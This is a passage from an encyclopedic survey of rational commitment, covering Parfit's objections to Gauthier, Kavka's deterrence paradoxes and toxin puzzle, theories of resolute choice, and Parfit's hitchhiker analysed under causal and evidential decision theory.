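Parfit then changed the story so that the man would have died some time ago if he had not been a threat-ignorer, perhaps because he would have obeyed an order that turned out to be fatal. He has gained more from the disposition than he is about to lose, so under (B) it is rational for him to keep the coconut and die. Parfit could see the appeal of remaining trustworthy after one has gained from it, even when it becomes a burden, but he saw no reason for someone to die because ignoring threats had once saved his life. To rule out the thought that death might be better than slavery, he added that a rescue party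 has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut.

Parfit suggested that Gauthier could deal with this case by moving to a third principle:

(C) If a person has reason to believe that having a disposition is making his life go better now, it is rational for him to act on the disposition.

Part of Parfit's case for the move is that Gauthier must admit that the man should now try to lose his disposition. Parfit argues that it is in anyone's interests to be a person who loses his dispositions whenever they become disastrous. This is doubtful on the island, because if the woman knew that the man would stop ignoring threats whenever ignoring them became disastrous, she would make only disastrous threats, and he would be her slave again. Gauthier had said that any exception might have made the disposition less valuable in the first place. But the arrival of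 the rescue party supports Parfit's argument, because a man who would give way only when rescuers were on the beach would lose very little protection before they came.

The early farmer in Hume's story shows what (C) would cost Gauthier. Suppose that the farmer has made himself trustworthy, his neighbour has helped him, and he is about to leave for Florida. The principles give these answers to the question of whether it is rational to act on the disposition:

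| | (A) | (B) | (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man keeps the coconut and dies | Yes | No | No |
| He does so after the disposition once saved his life | Yes | Yes | No |
| The early farmer returns his neighbour's help | Yes | Yes | No |

The farmer has gained 10 from being trustworthy and will lose 4 by returning the help, so he is better off on the whole and (B) supports keeping his word. But by the second harvest he already has the 10 and can only lose 4 by being trustworthy, so (C) gives him no reason to return the help. Parfit argues that Gauthier showed, at most, that being trustworthy benefits a person while he is negotiating agreements. Sometimes he is negotiating a new agreement when an old one falls due, and being trustworthy still benefits him. When he isn't, and could break his promise quickly and in secret, he would do better to become self-interested for just long enough to break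 it.

Gauthier wanted to show that it is always rational to keep such promises, so he could not easily accept (C). He might have said that people who break their word can never count on keeping it secret. But that is the old claim that honesty is the best policy, and his argument was new because it did not depend on this claim. He might also have said that a trustworthy man is unable to break his promise, so it makes no sense to say that he ought to. Parfit replied that the man on the island might also be unable to hand over the coconut, and this would not make it rational for him to die. If only a person's own desires and dispositions stop him, he could have acted otherwise in the sense that matters.

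Gauthier's theory covered both assurances and deterrent threats in 1984, but by 1994 he had narrowed it to assurances, according to a later paper by MacIntosh.

### The father who burns his manuscripts

(C) does not help Gauthier with the case of the drugged father, because being mad is good for the father as long as the robber is in the house. Meanwhile, as Parfit describes in *Bombs and Coconuts*, the father beats his children because he loves them and burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them.

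Gauthier agreed that it was rational for the father to make himself mad, and thought that his acts while mad were rational too. He pointed out that these acts convince the robber that threats are useless. Since they benefit the father, they are rational under S as well as G, and the case is not an example of rational irrationality.

Parfit therefore amended the example. The robber sees the father take the drug and knows that it causes temporary madness, so he needs no further proof. In this version, burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, but the father still has the best disposition for the occasion, so under G it is rational for him to burn them. Parfit found this very hard to believe. Even Hume, he noted, required a rational person to be trying to achieve his aims, but the father is trying to frustrate his. If the father killed his children, the harm would outweigh the good of being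 mad, so Gauthier would not have to call the killing rational.

Gauthier conceded that people might hesitate to call the father's acts rational, but said that he and Parfit were both using "rationality" as a technical term. Parfit replied that he had been asking what it is rational to do in the ordinary sense. He argued that if Gauthier was only giving the word a new meaning, Gauthier's view was trivial, since everyone agrees that the father's acts result from a useful state of mind.

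Gauthier could also have limited his principle to things people choose to do with a clear head, and agreed with Parfit about the manuscripts. MacIntosh observes that we can ask whether it is rational to build a machine without asking whether the machine is rational, and that we might treat reflexes and habits the same way. The father's drug is much like a machine that he switches on, whereas someone who keeps a promise knows what he is doing and why. Limiting the principle would not have helped Gauthier with the coconut, though, because the man on the island is thinking clearly when he refuses to hand it over.

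Parfit also gives an everyday example. Kate's strongest desire is that her books should be as good as possible, and she often works so hard that she becomes exhausted and depressed. She believes that only happiness is good for her, so she thinks it is irrational to work like this. But if she cared less about her books, she would find her work boring and be less happy overall. She therefore has reason to keep the desire, and thinks it is worth the bad days. Many people would say that Kate is perfectly rational to work so hard. They may think her books are worth some unhappiness, but Parfit's description depends on Kate's own view that only her happiness counts.

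### Intending to retaliate and retaliating

The philosopher David Lewis had objected as soon as Gauthier argued that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World* (1984), Lewis agreed with most of Gauthier's article, including the point that deterrence is only sometimes puzzling. There is no puzzle if a government can deter its enemy by bluffing or by making retaliation automatic, or if retaliating would serve some purpose when the time came. The puzzle arises when only a sincere intention to retaliate will deter the enemy and retaliating would be useless.

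Lewis saw no contradiction even in this case. Forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts, he thought, so we should judge them separately. A government should form the intention to retaliate because this is the best way to prevent an attack, but if the attack comes anyway, it should not retaliate, since that would only do more harm.

Gauthier called this position inconsistent. He argued that to call an act irrational is to say that one should not perform it, and that a person who accepts a deterrent policy cannot then reject the acts it requires. Lewis replied that he used "irrational" in the same sense, and that his two judgements were opposed but consistent because they were about different acts. He thought it sad that doing what one should might cause one to do what one shouldn't.

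Parfit went further and denied that the policy requires the acts. This is easy to see with deterrence, since nobody retaliates if the policy succeeds. It is less obvious with promises, because a man who makes himself trustworthy must expect to keep his word. But Parfit argued that even here the person benefits from his disposition and not from what it makes him do. The neighbour helps the early farmer because he can see that the farmer will return the help. By the time the farmer does so, his own crop is already in the barn. Parfit called such acts unwelcome side effects. We can accept a disposition that leads to them, as a patient may accept a treatment that will make him sick, and still believe that the acts are irrational.

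The comparison with side effects is imperfect because an intention is more closely linked to the intended act than a medicine is to the nausea it causes. A patient can take a second medicine to prevent the nausea and still get the benefit of the first. But a person cannot sincerely intend to do something while planning to avoid it. If the farmer arranged beforehand not to return the help, he would no longer intend to return it, and a neighbour who could tell would not help him.

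In a footnote, Lewis considered a related point in Gauthier's favor. To implant an intention to retaliate in himself, a person has to implant a desire that will motivate him to carry it out. Retaliating would satisfy that desire, so it would be rational after all. Lewis answered that if the new desire does not fit with the rest of what the person wants, retaliating is rational only in a minimal sense, because it satisfies one desire but does not serve his desires as a whole.

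MacIntosh rejects Gauthier's argument but still thinks that both the intention to retaliate and the retaliation itself can be rational, provided one changes what one wants. If a government that wants to minimise harm can do so by coming to prefer retaliation, it is rational for it to change its preference. When it later retaliates, it is doing what it then most wants to do, so it is rational in the usual sense. In the demand game, this would be like the defender working himself into a rage in which yielding feels like −12. MacIntosh can therefore keep the rule that rational people do what best satisfies their preferences, but he has to accept that it may be rational to want something terrible. Lewis would still ask how the new preference fits with the person's others.

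Both sides of the dispute have some appeal in an ordinary sale. Gerald Dworkin (1985), in *Nuclear Intentions*, imagines a seller who would take as little as $100 for an object and a buyer who would pay up to $150. Each knows the other's limit. The buyer offers $110, and the seller commits himself to taking no less than $125, hoping that she will offer more. If she doesn't, he would gain by accepting $110. Dworkin says that the seller may reconsider if he decides that he should never have made the commitment, or if his values have changed, but not merely because the commitment has failed, since he always knew that it might.

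This is close to Gauthier's complaint about double counting, but Dworkin sided with Lewis and Kavka. He argued that carrying out a failed threat is irrational, because the person has a reason not to do it and no independent reason to do it. He added that the person may not be irrational, because they are acting on a commitment it was rational to make.

Lewis also considered how to judge the people involved in moral terms. Suppose American missile crews have formed the intention to retaliate because this is the best way to protect their country. They have done right, but they are now ready to commit massacres that would achieve only vengeance. Lewis called such a person a strange mixture of good and evil, and saw no need for an overall verdict. He did not think any of this was a guide to policy, and he called the paradox "bogus" as a description of the nuclear deterrence that the United States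 actually practised.

### Kagan's objection

Gauthier also argued that people will be better off if they accept G than if they accept S. In the original version of this argument, he began by assuming S, under which it is rational to do whatever will benefit oneself most. A person will benefit from changing his theory of rationality from S to G, so it is rational to make the change. Gauthier concluded that G is the true theory. Parfit reads him this way, as does the philosopher Stephen Darwall, who describes Gauthier as holding that a theory is correct because agents should accept it.

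The philosopher Shelly Kagan suggested an objection in a letter to Parfit. S and G are incompatible, so if S is true, G must be false. If S is false, G might be true, but the fact that believing G would be rational under S does not support G, because S is then a mistaken theory of rationality. Either way, Gauthier's argument fails. Parfit had used the same reasoning in *Reasons and Persons*, where he remarked that if some false theory implied that we should believe the Earth is flat, this would be no evidence that it is.

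Even if this objection succeeds, G could be true for some other reason. Gauthier later argued for G directly, without starting from S, but it seemed to Parfit that his main claim was still that we would benefit from accepting G. Parfit replied that this benefit gives us only a practical reason to accept G, which makes the belief useful to have, and not an epistemic reason, which bears on whether it is true. A man with a fatal illness might have a good practical reason to pay a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy, but his belief would still be false.

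Gauthier had already conceded a very similar point when he imagined a demon who rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality and agreed that those beliefs could still be false. Parfit added that the demon might reward the belief that nobody acts rationally unless he is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. Parfit thought that unless Gauthier could show that G was true as well as useful, he would have shown only that the belief that it is rational to act morally is a useful illusion.

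Gauthier also favoured G because it makes being rational less of a curse. Under S, people can lose by being rational, as the two farmers do when they harvest alone. Parfit did not think this was a fault in S. Gauthier admitted that even under G, a demon could reward people for reasoning badly. He could have avoided this too by defining good reasoning as whatever reasoning benefits the reasoner, but Parfit said that crazy reasoning would not become rational just because it was beneficial.

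### What each side has to accept

Each of the three principles has an unwelcome result for Gauthier. Under (A) or (B), it can be rational for a man to die over a coconut when his rescuers are already on the beach. Under (C), Gauthier loses his argument for keeping a promise one could safely break. Under all three, he has to call it rational for the father to burn his manuscripts, unless he limits his theory to acts people choose with a clear head.

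On Parfit's view, nobody in these situations can always obey S. If a person could improve his dispositions and doesn't, he acts irrationally. If he does improve them, they will sometimes make him act irrationally later. Parfit accepted this, and argued that the father's case shows that any plausible theory will have the same result. It would be irrational for the father not to take the drug, and once he has taken it he cannot avoid acting irrationally.

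Parfit also accepted that S might be what he called self-effacing. If people could never deceive one another, and would trust only those who believed that keeping promises was rational, each person might do best to stop believing S, and in the end nobody might believe it. Parfit thought it natural to hope for a simpler truth about rationality, but he didn't think this was a reason to expect one.

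The most awkward case for S is the early farmer who has made himself trustworthy. He ends up with 6, while a farmer known to be self-interested gets 0, yet under S he still acts irrationally when he returns the help. Parfit did not conclude that people should break such promises. He rejected S later in the book and said there might be other grounds for thinking it rational to keep one's word when doing so is worse for oneself. He denied only that the advantages of being trustworthy are enough to show this.

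S and G give people the same advice about which dispositions to acquire, but their dispute is about more than a word if what a person believes about rationality affects which dispositions he can have. Gauthier claimed that a government that thought retaliation irrational would be unable to form the intention to retaliate. Parfit thought that such beliefs could not always prevent a disposition, since the father becomes disposed to do things that he would have called irrational while he was sober. He allowed that they might often do so, and that someone who believes S might need drugs or hypnosis to become a person who follows through, while someone who believes G might simply be able to decide to. But a person who now believes S would first have to come to believe G, and it is hard to believe something only because the belief would be useful, so he might have to pay a hypnotist to give him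 the belief and then make him forget asking for it.

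## Can an agent simply decide to follow through?

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), Kavka argued that a good and rational person cannot form some of the intentions he ought to form, and may have to corrupt himself to form them. Gauthier came to think that such a person can often form the intention he needs by reasoning properly, though not when the intention is to carry out a ruinous threat.

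### A good person's difficulty with threats

Kavka's paradoxes concern a kind of case that Gauthier later took up, in which only a sincere intention to retaliate is likely to prevent a terrible attack. Retaliating would harm innocent people, though no more than the attack would, and if the attack comes anyway, the defender will have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate. Kavka expected few real situations to fit this description, because a bluff usually has a good chance of working. He thought nuclear deterrence might fit it, since strategists often claimed that only a real intention to retaliate would deter an attack.

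He argued that in this situation it is right to intend to do something wrong. This contradicts the principle, mostly taken for granted by moral philosophers, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. A man who fails to commit a murder only because his victim has a heart attack first is as bad as a murderer. A man who resolves to kill his neighbour at the next insult is hardly better if no insult comes.

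Kavka replied that most intentions affect the world only through the acts they lead to, whereas a deterrent intention also affects what someone else does. The defender wants to have the intention and accepts a small risk of acting on it, but he does not want to retaliate, either for its own sake or as a means to something else.

To conclude that the agent should form the intention, Kavka had to assume that consequences can override other moral considerations when a disaster involving grave injustice is at stake. He applied this assumption only to acts that carry at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, so that people who think killing the innocent is always wrong could still accept it. Someone who thinks even intending to kill the innocent is always wrong would reject it.

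A rational and good defender cannot form the intention to retaliate. Because he is good, he treats the moral reasons against retaliating as conclusive, and because he is rational, he is not disposed to act against reasons he treats as conclusive. He could pledge to retaliate, but Kavka counts this as only trying to form the intention. Even if the pledge did leave him disposed to retaliate, his intention would not be rational, because the disposition would conflict with his own view of the reasons for and against the act. A vengeful man would not have this difficulty. Kavka calls the good man "a captive in the prison of his own virtue" because his goodness prevents him from doing the right thing, which here is to form the intention.

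Kavka concluded that a good man who needs to deter an enemy should try to corrupt himself. Strategists already knew that a defender could hand the decision to retaliate to a vengeful agent or an automatic machine. Kavka added that the defender's own future self could be that agent. The defender can't change himself just by deciding to, so he has to start some process that will change his values, such as re-education. Kavka compares him to a lazy but ambitious student who enrols at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. He would have to stay corrupt for as long as he had an enemy to deter, whereas the father in Parfit's example needed to be mad for only a quarter of an hour.

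Kavka considered the objection that a defender would do better to bluff than to corrupt himself, and replied that the defender can try to corrupt himself and bluff if that fails. Some defenders already have the vices that deterrence requires, and it may be wrong for them to reform.

The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued that nobody can justifiably sacrifice his moral integrity, because a person who does what is justified keeps his integrity. This is true if doing wrong is the only way to lose one's virtue, but Kavka pointed out that a person can also lose it by rightly starting a process that later makes him worse. He imagined one person who refuses to corrupt himself, one who succeeds in corrupting himself, and one who sincerely tries but fails, and noticed that we tend to most admire the one who tries and fails.

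### A million dollars for an intention

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) removes the moral reasons and the risk of war that complicate the nuclear case. A billionaire offers to pay a man a million dollars if, at midnight, he intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make him painfully ill for a day but do him no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check his intention. If he passes, the money will be in his account by ten in the morning, and he will then be free to change his mind about drinking.

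The man would gladly accept a day of illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon he will already have the money or have missed it, and drinking the toxin can only make him ill. He considers forming the intention tonight and changing his mind in the morning. If he plans to change his mind, however, he does not intend to drink the toxin.

His son, a strategist at the Pentagon, suggests arranging a penalty, as Schelling's house buyer did. The man could arrange that if he doesn't drink, everything he owns goes to the political party he likes least, or a hitman kills him. His daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract rules out such arrangements, along with hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. A promise to himself would help only if he were the unusual kind of person who never releases himself from such promises, and he isn't. As midnight approaches, he keeps muttering "I will drink that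 toxin."

Kavka thought the man would find it impossible, or at least extremely hard, to win the money. If an intention were an order he could give himself, he could simply give it at the required time. But Kavka held that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. The money gives the man a reason to intend to drink, but he has no reason to actually drink. His reasons for acting limit what he can intend, just as evidence limits what he can believe.

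Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the argument in steps, which can be shortened as follows:

1. Whether the man gets the money does not depend on what he does tomorrow afternoon.
2. He will therefore have no good reason to drink the toxin then, and a substantial reason not to.
3. He can see this tonight.
4. Nobody can intend to do what he believes he will have no good reason to do and a substantial reason not to do.
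5. The man therefore cannot intend to drink the toxin, so he cannot win the money.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many of us might unknowingly get around this problem by giving in to a superstitious fear that taking the money and not drinking would bring bad luck. Someone with this fear could be confident that he would drink, so he could easily intend to. But he could not consciously plan to rely on the fear, and the fear would not show that drinking was rational.

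Gauthier accepts step 4. He denies that step 2 follows from step 1, because he thinks the man can have a good reason to drink even though drinking will not bring him any money.

### Choosing a whole course of action

In the harvest game, the early farmer would do best if he sincerely assured his neighbour that he would return the help, accepted the help and then stayed at home. Gauthier points out that the farmer cannot choose this course at the outset, because choosing to give a sincere assurance includes intending to keep it. He could still end up following it if he later changed his mind. With the payoffs used earlier, he can choose between harvesting alone, for 0, and giving an assurance and keeping it, for 6. Returning the help is part of the best course he can choose, and in Gauthier's view this gives him a reason to return it.

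The toxin puzzle has the same structure. The man cannot choose both to intend to drink the toxin and not to drink it, so he can either stay as he is or get a million dollars and a day's illness. Gauthier concludes that the man should form the intention and then drink. Gauthier knows that people find this mad, but he thinks it is mad not to be the sort of person who would drink.

Gauthier asks his critics to imagine that the man could convince the billionaire only by spending the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in his mouth and a time lock set to release the toxin in the morning. Most people would agree that a million dollars was worth such a night. Gauthier argues that it must then be rational for the man just to decide to drink, since he would get the same money without the miserable night.

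This does not settle the matter, because a man on the couch never has to decide to drink. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, MacIntosh (2013) observes that when someone locks in his later behaviour, only the act of locking it in has to be rational. The critic can agree that simply deciding to drink would be even better for the man than the couch, if he could do it, and still say that it is irrational for him to drink when nothing forces him to.

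Gauthier therefore has to say why reasons for a whole course of action should also be reasons for its last step. His critic compares rational action to true belief. Just as it may be useful to believe something false, it may be useful to think that drinking the toxin is rational when it isn't. Gauthier rejects the comparison. A belief is true or false regardless of the reasoning that led to it, but he sees no comparable standard for a single act. The purpose of practical reasoning is to make one's life go well, so he judges a way of reasoning by all its effects, including the assurances that other people will accept from someone who reasons that way. On this view, an act is rational if the best way of reasoning leads to it, even when another act would now be better for the person.

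This is also Gauthier's answer to Parfit's complaint that a theory of rationality can be useful without being true. Gauthier thinks the correct way to deliberate is whichever way best serves one's aim. He grants that the critic's view is consistent, but on that view a person can deliberate correctly and still defeat his own aim. Gauthier sees no reason to accept this if another account avoids it. Someone who agrees with Parfit will say that this is only a practical reason to prefer Gauthier's account.

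### Why a failed threat is different

According to Gauthier, a rational person makes a commitment only if he expects to do better by making and keeping it than by making none. When the time comes, he keeps it as long as keeping it still leaves him better off than if he had never made it. The table applies this test to the early farmer, the man with the toxin and the defender in the demand game.

| | If he keeps the commitment | If he breaks it | If he had never made it |
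|---|---|---|---|
| Early farmer, after his neighbour has helped | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Man with the toxin, after the money arrives | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million | Nothing |
| Defender, after the challenger's demand | −10 | 4 | 4 |

All three would now do better by breaking the commitment. But the farmer and the man with the toxin should keep it, because keeping it leaves them better off than if they had never made it. The defender should not carry out his threat, because doing so leaves him worse off than if he had never made it. Without the threat, the challenger would have made her demand and he would have yielded, for a payoff of 4.

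In Gauthier's own example, two farmers maintain a lane together. The farmer at the far end decides to stop helping with the stretch they share, because his neighbour will have to maintain it anyway. The neighbour threatens to let it fall into ruin. If the threat fails and the neighbour carries it out, he loses the use of the lane, which is worse for him than doing all the work. Carrying out a threat is normally worse for the person who made it than putting up with whatever it was meant to prevent. A rational person can foresee that he would not carry out such a threat, so he cannot sincerely make it.

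In the 1980s Gauthier held that someone should carry out a threat if he had been right to make it, given what he knew then. He later abandoned this view because someone whose threat fails learns that making it was not his best course of action, though he had believed it was. The farmer who has received his neighbour's help learns no such thing, because his assurance worked as he intended. Dworkin's seller might object that he always knew his commitment could fail, which is true, but he did not know that it would.

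The new test also rules out some useful assurances. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer gets 5 if nobody helps anyone. If he and his neighbour help each other, he has a four-in-five chance of getting 8 and a one-in-five chance of getting 0. That averages 6.4, so he would like to promise his help whatever happens. But if he is unlucky, he will be worse off than if he had never promised, and under the new test he should then break his word. He can therefore sincerely promise only that he will help if he is lucky. That promise is worth 0.8 × 10, or 8, to the neighbour, who gets 9 by not helping. The neighbour therefore refuses, although an unconditional promise would have suited them both.

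Gauthier partly solves this problem by letting people adopt policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts its prices. Retaliating on one occasion can cost the firm more than it gains, yet the firm may still be better off than if it had never had the policy. If so, it should retaliate. Suppose the defender has a policy of fighting every challenger who makes a demand. Compared with always yielding, he gains 6 from each challenger he deters and loses 14 in each fight. If he has deterred three challengers and a fourth makes her demand, he should fight, because he will still be ahead by 18 − 14 = 4. If he has deterred only two and expects to deter no more, he should yield.

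The policy cannot include what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. Even if the threat were very unlikely to fail, the disaster would outweigh everything the person had gained from the policy. A rational person would therefore not carry out the threat, and so cannot sincerely make it. Gauthier accepts that such a threat might have saved him from serious misfortune. He thinks no account of reasons can guarantee that a person's life will go best as judged from every point in it. Kavka's nuclear defender would have to make such a threat, so he still cannot form the intention he needs without tampering with himself.

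Judging a policy by its total effects also raises one of Parfit's objections again. The threat-ignorer whose disposition once saved his life is better off than if he had never had it, even if he now dies because he refuses to give up a coconut. If his disposition counts as a policy, this standard implies that he should refuse, even though he will die.

### Plans, resolutions and regret

Edward McClennen, who developed the idea of resolute choice in the 1990s, reached much the same view of the toxin puzzle as Gauthier. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both hold that a rational person deliberates in the way that best serves his concerns and acts on the result, even when this means sticking to a plan he would now prefer to drop. On this view, if he did well to plan to drink the toxin, rationality requires him to drink it.

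Whether a resolute defender should fight after his threat fails depends on how we judge his decision to adopt the plan. If the plan only had to look best at the time, he should fight. But Levy mentions that McClennen described the choice in the toxin puzzle as a coordination problem within one person. In that puzzle, the person at midnight and the same person the next afternoon both prefer a million dollars and a day's illness to neither. The defender, once challenged, gets only a fight from his plan. If a plan has to be good for both the earlier and the later self, he can yield without being irresolute.

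Michael Bratman starts from the fact that people need plans to achieve anything complicated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks there is a general rational pressure to stick to a plan as long as there is no problem with it. John Broome's version of the story of Abraham illustrates what can go wrong without this pressure. God has told Abraham to sacrifice his son Isaac, and Abraham can find no way to weigh obedience against Isaac's life. He sets out to obey, then turns back at the foot of the mountain. Each decision is defensible, but together they leave him worse off than if he had stayed at home, because he has damaged his son's trust. The pressure to stick to a plan would prevent this, but it would do so by making Abraham more likely to kill Isaac.

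Bratman also holds that a planner should consider how he will see things when the plan is over, and should usually not change the plan in ways he will then regret. He applies this to a puzzle by Warren Quinn. A man wears a device that can pass an electric current through his body at any of 1,001 settings, starting from zero. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never permanently go back down. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, so he always prefers to take the money. If he keeps going, he will end up in excruciating pain that no amount of money could make up for. Under Bratman's no-regret condition, the man should decide on a setting and stop there, even though he would prefer to go one higher when he reaches it.

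Bratman's condition helps someone who would otherwise give in to temptation, but it does little to make a bargainer's word credible. It does not help the man with the toxin. If he pours the toxin away, he will spend the evening healthy and a million dollars richer, with nothing to regret. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about this puzzle. The condition doesn't support carrying out a single failed threat either, because the defender will be glad that he took 4 instead of −10. It also gives the early farmer no reason to return the help, because he is indifferent to his neighbour and will not regret keeping his 10 in Florida.

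Richard Holton's work on resolutions addresses when a change of mind shows weakness of will. The traditional answer is that a person is weak-willed when he acts against his own better judgement. For Holton, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, he is weak-willed if he acts irresolutely. A man who has resolved to drink the toxin and loses his nerve at the smell might be weak-willed in this sense, as might a defender who backs down when the challenger arrives. This would not show that either of them was wrong about what to do.

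### Coming to care about the promise

MacIntosh thinks all these problems arise because the agent still wants what he wanted before. The flaw Vorobej found in Gauthier's earlier theory, which MacIntosh calls the reversion problem, therefore affects the 1994 theory too. Once the neighbour has helped, the early farmer would do best to give up his intention to return the help.

MacIntosh also claims that Gauthier's 1994 theory contradicts itself. Suppose a government could have itself brainwashed into wanting to retaliate, and that this would almost certainly prevent an attack. Under the theory, the government should arrange the brainwashing, because refusing would leave it worse off. But MacIntosh says the theory also forbids this, because the brainwashing would produce an intention to do something irrational. A follower of Parfit would deny the contradiction, because the father in Parfit's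 example acts rationally when he takes the drug, although he knows it will make him act irrationally.

MacIntosh proposes, as he had for nuclear retaliation, that the agent change what he wants before he commits himself. The early farmer must come to care more about keeping his promise than about the 4 he would save by breaking it. The government must come to want to minimise all harm except the harm of carrying out a threat it had to make to prevent an attack. It then has no reason to change back after the attack, since that would stop it from doing what it now wants.

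By the same reasoning, the man with the toxin should come to want to drink it, and the defender should come to want to fight. MacIntosh, unlike Gauthier, therefore thinks it can be rational to carry out even an apocalyptic threat. He makes an exception if the agent discovers that nothing could have made the enemy less likely to attack, because the agent's new desire is only to retaliate against enemies the threat might have deterred.

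If an agent needed a hypnotist to change his desires, the change would not show that a clear-headed agent can simply decide to follow through. MacIntosh argues that he doesn't need one. A rational person comes to want to do something when he sees that it is a means to what he wants, and he changes his beliefs when he sees new evidence, without needing a pill for either. MacIntosh thinks that a fully rational person's desires would change just as automatically whenever the change would serve his existing desires, and that anyone whose desires don't respond this way is to that extent irrational.

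Kavka had used the comparison with belief to support the opposite conclusion. Evidence changes a belief because it bears on whether the belief is true, whereas a prize for holding the belief does not. MacIntosh follows Hume's view that no desire is rational or irrational because of what it is a desire for, so he can reply that desires have nothing comparable to truth. If so, the usefulness of a desire may be the only thing about it that reason can assess. But someone who thinks that pain is a reason not to want the toxin, whatever the reward for wanting it, will side with Kavka. Even someone who accepts Hume's view may still, at midnight, want to avoid being ill.

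The new desires may also be terrible. An editor of the journal that published the paper objected that the life of someone who has to carry out such a threat is going horribly, whatever he has come to want. MacIntosh replied that no fixed standard of a good life could coherently guide an agent through the nuclear case, and that the agent need not become a total monster, since he makes an exception for only one kind of harm. Kavka would still have called this corruption, because his good man had to become someone who gives certain reasons the wrong weight. MacIntosh's agent does much the same, but MacIntosh denies that the new weights are wrong.

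### Is it rule-worship to stick to a plan?

Philosophers sometimes accuse people of rule-worship for following a rule when they can see that breaking it would do more good. The man who drinks the toxin seems open to the same charge. He has the money, nobody will know or care what he does, and he makes himself ill because he planned to.

Levy develops this objection by attacking Gauthier's step from a rational intention to a rational act. Normally both are rational for the same reason, because an intention is good only if the act is. In the toxin case, however, the intention to drink is rational because it earns a million dollars, while drinking earns nothing. Levy sees no way to "bootstrap" a rational act of self-harm from a profitable intention.

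Levy argues that the man can't justify drinking by saying that he promised himself he would. In Levy's view, an intention formed purely to get rich creates no moral obligation, and the man wrongs nobody by dropping it. At most he has an obligation to his own interests, which by the afternoon are better served by not drinking. Levy adds that thinking in terms of rules would not change this if the rule covered only cases like the toxin, where it is rational to intend to do something that will harm oneself.

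That last point is questionable. If the man accepted a rule of not drinking in such cases, he would know at midnight that he was not going to drink, and he would fail the scan. Following a rule of drinking would get him a million dollars and a day's illness, so even the best narrow rule for him tells him to drink. The critic can still reply that this is a reason to be someone who follows the rule, but that following it on the afternoon itself does no good.

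Gauthier denies that he is asking anyone to be mindlessly loyal to the past. A person may drop his plan if his circumstances turn out quite different from those he expected, or if he decides that he never had good reason to adopt it. From 1994, Gauthier also required him to drop it if keeping it would leave him worse off than if he had never made it. Having made a plan therefore justifies keeping it only if he gained more from being able to make it than he will lose by carrying it out.

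Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman question whether even resisting temptation requires resoluteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes their example of someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. No single extra second of surfing will stop him from finishing the memo, but enough of them together will. He has to stop early enough to finish, but he doesn't have to stop at a moment he chose beforehand. If they are right, the cases in which resoluteness looks most sensible do not show that a person should ever do something because he planned to.

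In his later work (2014, 2018), Bratman moves away from the idea that a resolute person acts against his present preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports his suggestion that when rationality requires someone to stick to a plan he would now prefer to drop, there may be rational pressure on him to change that preference. This brings Bratman closer to MacIntosh, though for MacIntosh the pressure comes from the advantage of having different desires rather than from the plan. It also weakens the charge of rule-worship, since someone who has changed his preference is doing what he wants. But a critic can then ask why having made a plan should be a reason to change the preference.

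Philosophers still disagree about whether to drink the toxin. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reported widespread agreement that Quinn's man should stop before the pain becomes unbearable, but no such agreement that anyone should drink the toxin. In *Mathematizing the Toxin Puzzle*, Wapner (2024) built a mathematical model to find the best course of action, but judged the action it recommended to be irrational and the model useless to a rational player.

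The man does not need to settle the dispute before midnight, because the scanner checks only whether he intends to drink. If Gauthier's argument has convinced him that drinking will be rational, he can form the intention and win the money even if the argument is wrong. If Kavka's argument has convinced him that drinking will be irrational, he cannot form the intention, even for a million dollars.

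## What do theories of rational choice say about the agent that keeps its word?

A selfish driver finds a man dying in the desert. She will take him to town if he is going to pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. Nothing can force him to pay once he is there, but she is very good at telling whether people mean what they say. Decision theorists call this case Parfit's hitchhiker, and *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) traces it to *Reasons and Persons*. The man is in much the same position as the farmer in Hume's story who gets help first and decides later whether to repay it.

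Suppose that the rescue is worth 1,000,000 to him, that he cares about nothing else except his money, and that the driver correctly predicts whether he will pay with probability *a*. A man who would pay gets a lift with probability *a* and ends up with 999,000. A man who would refuse gets a lift only if she misjudges him, but then he keeps the full 1,000,000. The payer therefore does better on average if

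*a* × 999,000 > (1 − *a*) × 1,000,000

This is true when *a* is above about 0.5003, so the driver only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, as Yudkowsky and Soares assume, a payer can expect 989,010 and a refuser 10,000.

The threshold is so low because the payment is tiny compared with the rescue. If an agent gains *B* from help and loses *c* by repaying it, repayers do better when the helper's accuracy is above *B*/(2*B* − *c*). The early farmer gains 10 from help and loses 4 by returning it, so his neighbour would have to judge him correctly more than 62.5 per cent of the time.

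### In the desert and in town

Under causal decision theory (CDT), a person should choose the act whose causal consequences he expects to be best. When the hitchhiker reaches town, paying can no longer cause his rescue. He will have 999,000 if he pays and 1,000,000 if he doesn't, so he refuses.

Under the main rival, evidential decision theory (EDT), he should choose the act he would be most pleased to learn he had chosen. This doesn't help the hitchhiker. When he decides whether to pay, he already knows he is in town, so learning that he had paid would only tell him he was $1,000 poorer. Under both theories, he can foresee in the desert that he will refuse to pay, so he can't honestly say he will, and the driver will probably leave him there.

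A follower of CDT would buy a binding device before the driver looked at him, such as a contract that took $2,000 from him if he failed to pay her. The contract would raise his chance of a lift from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, so it would be worth up to 979,010 to him. CDT counts this benefit because buying the contract would cause the driver to predict that he would pay.

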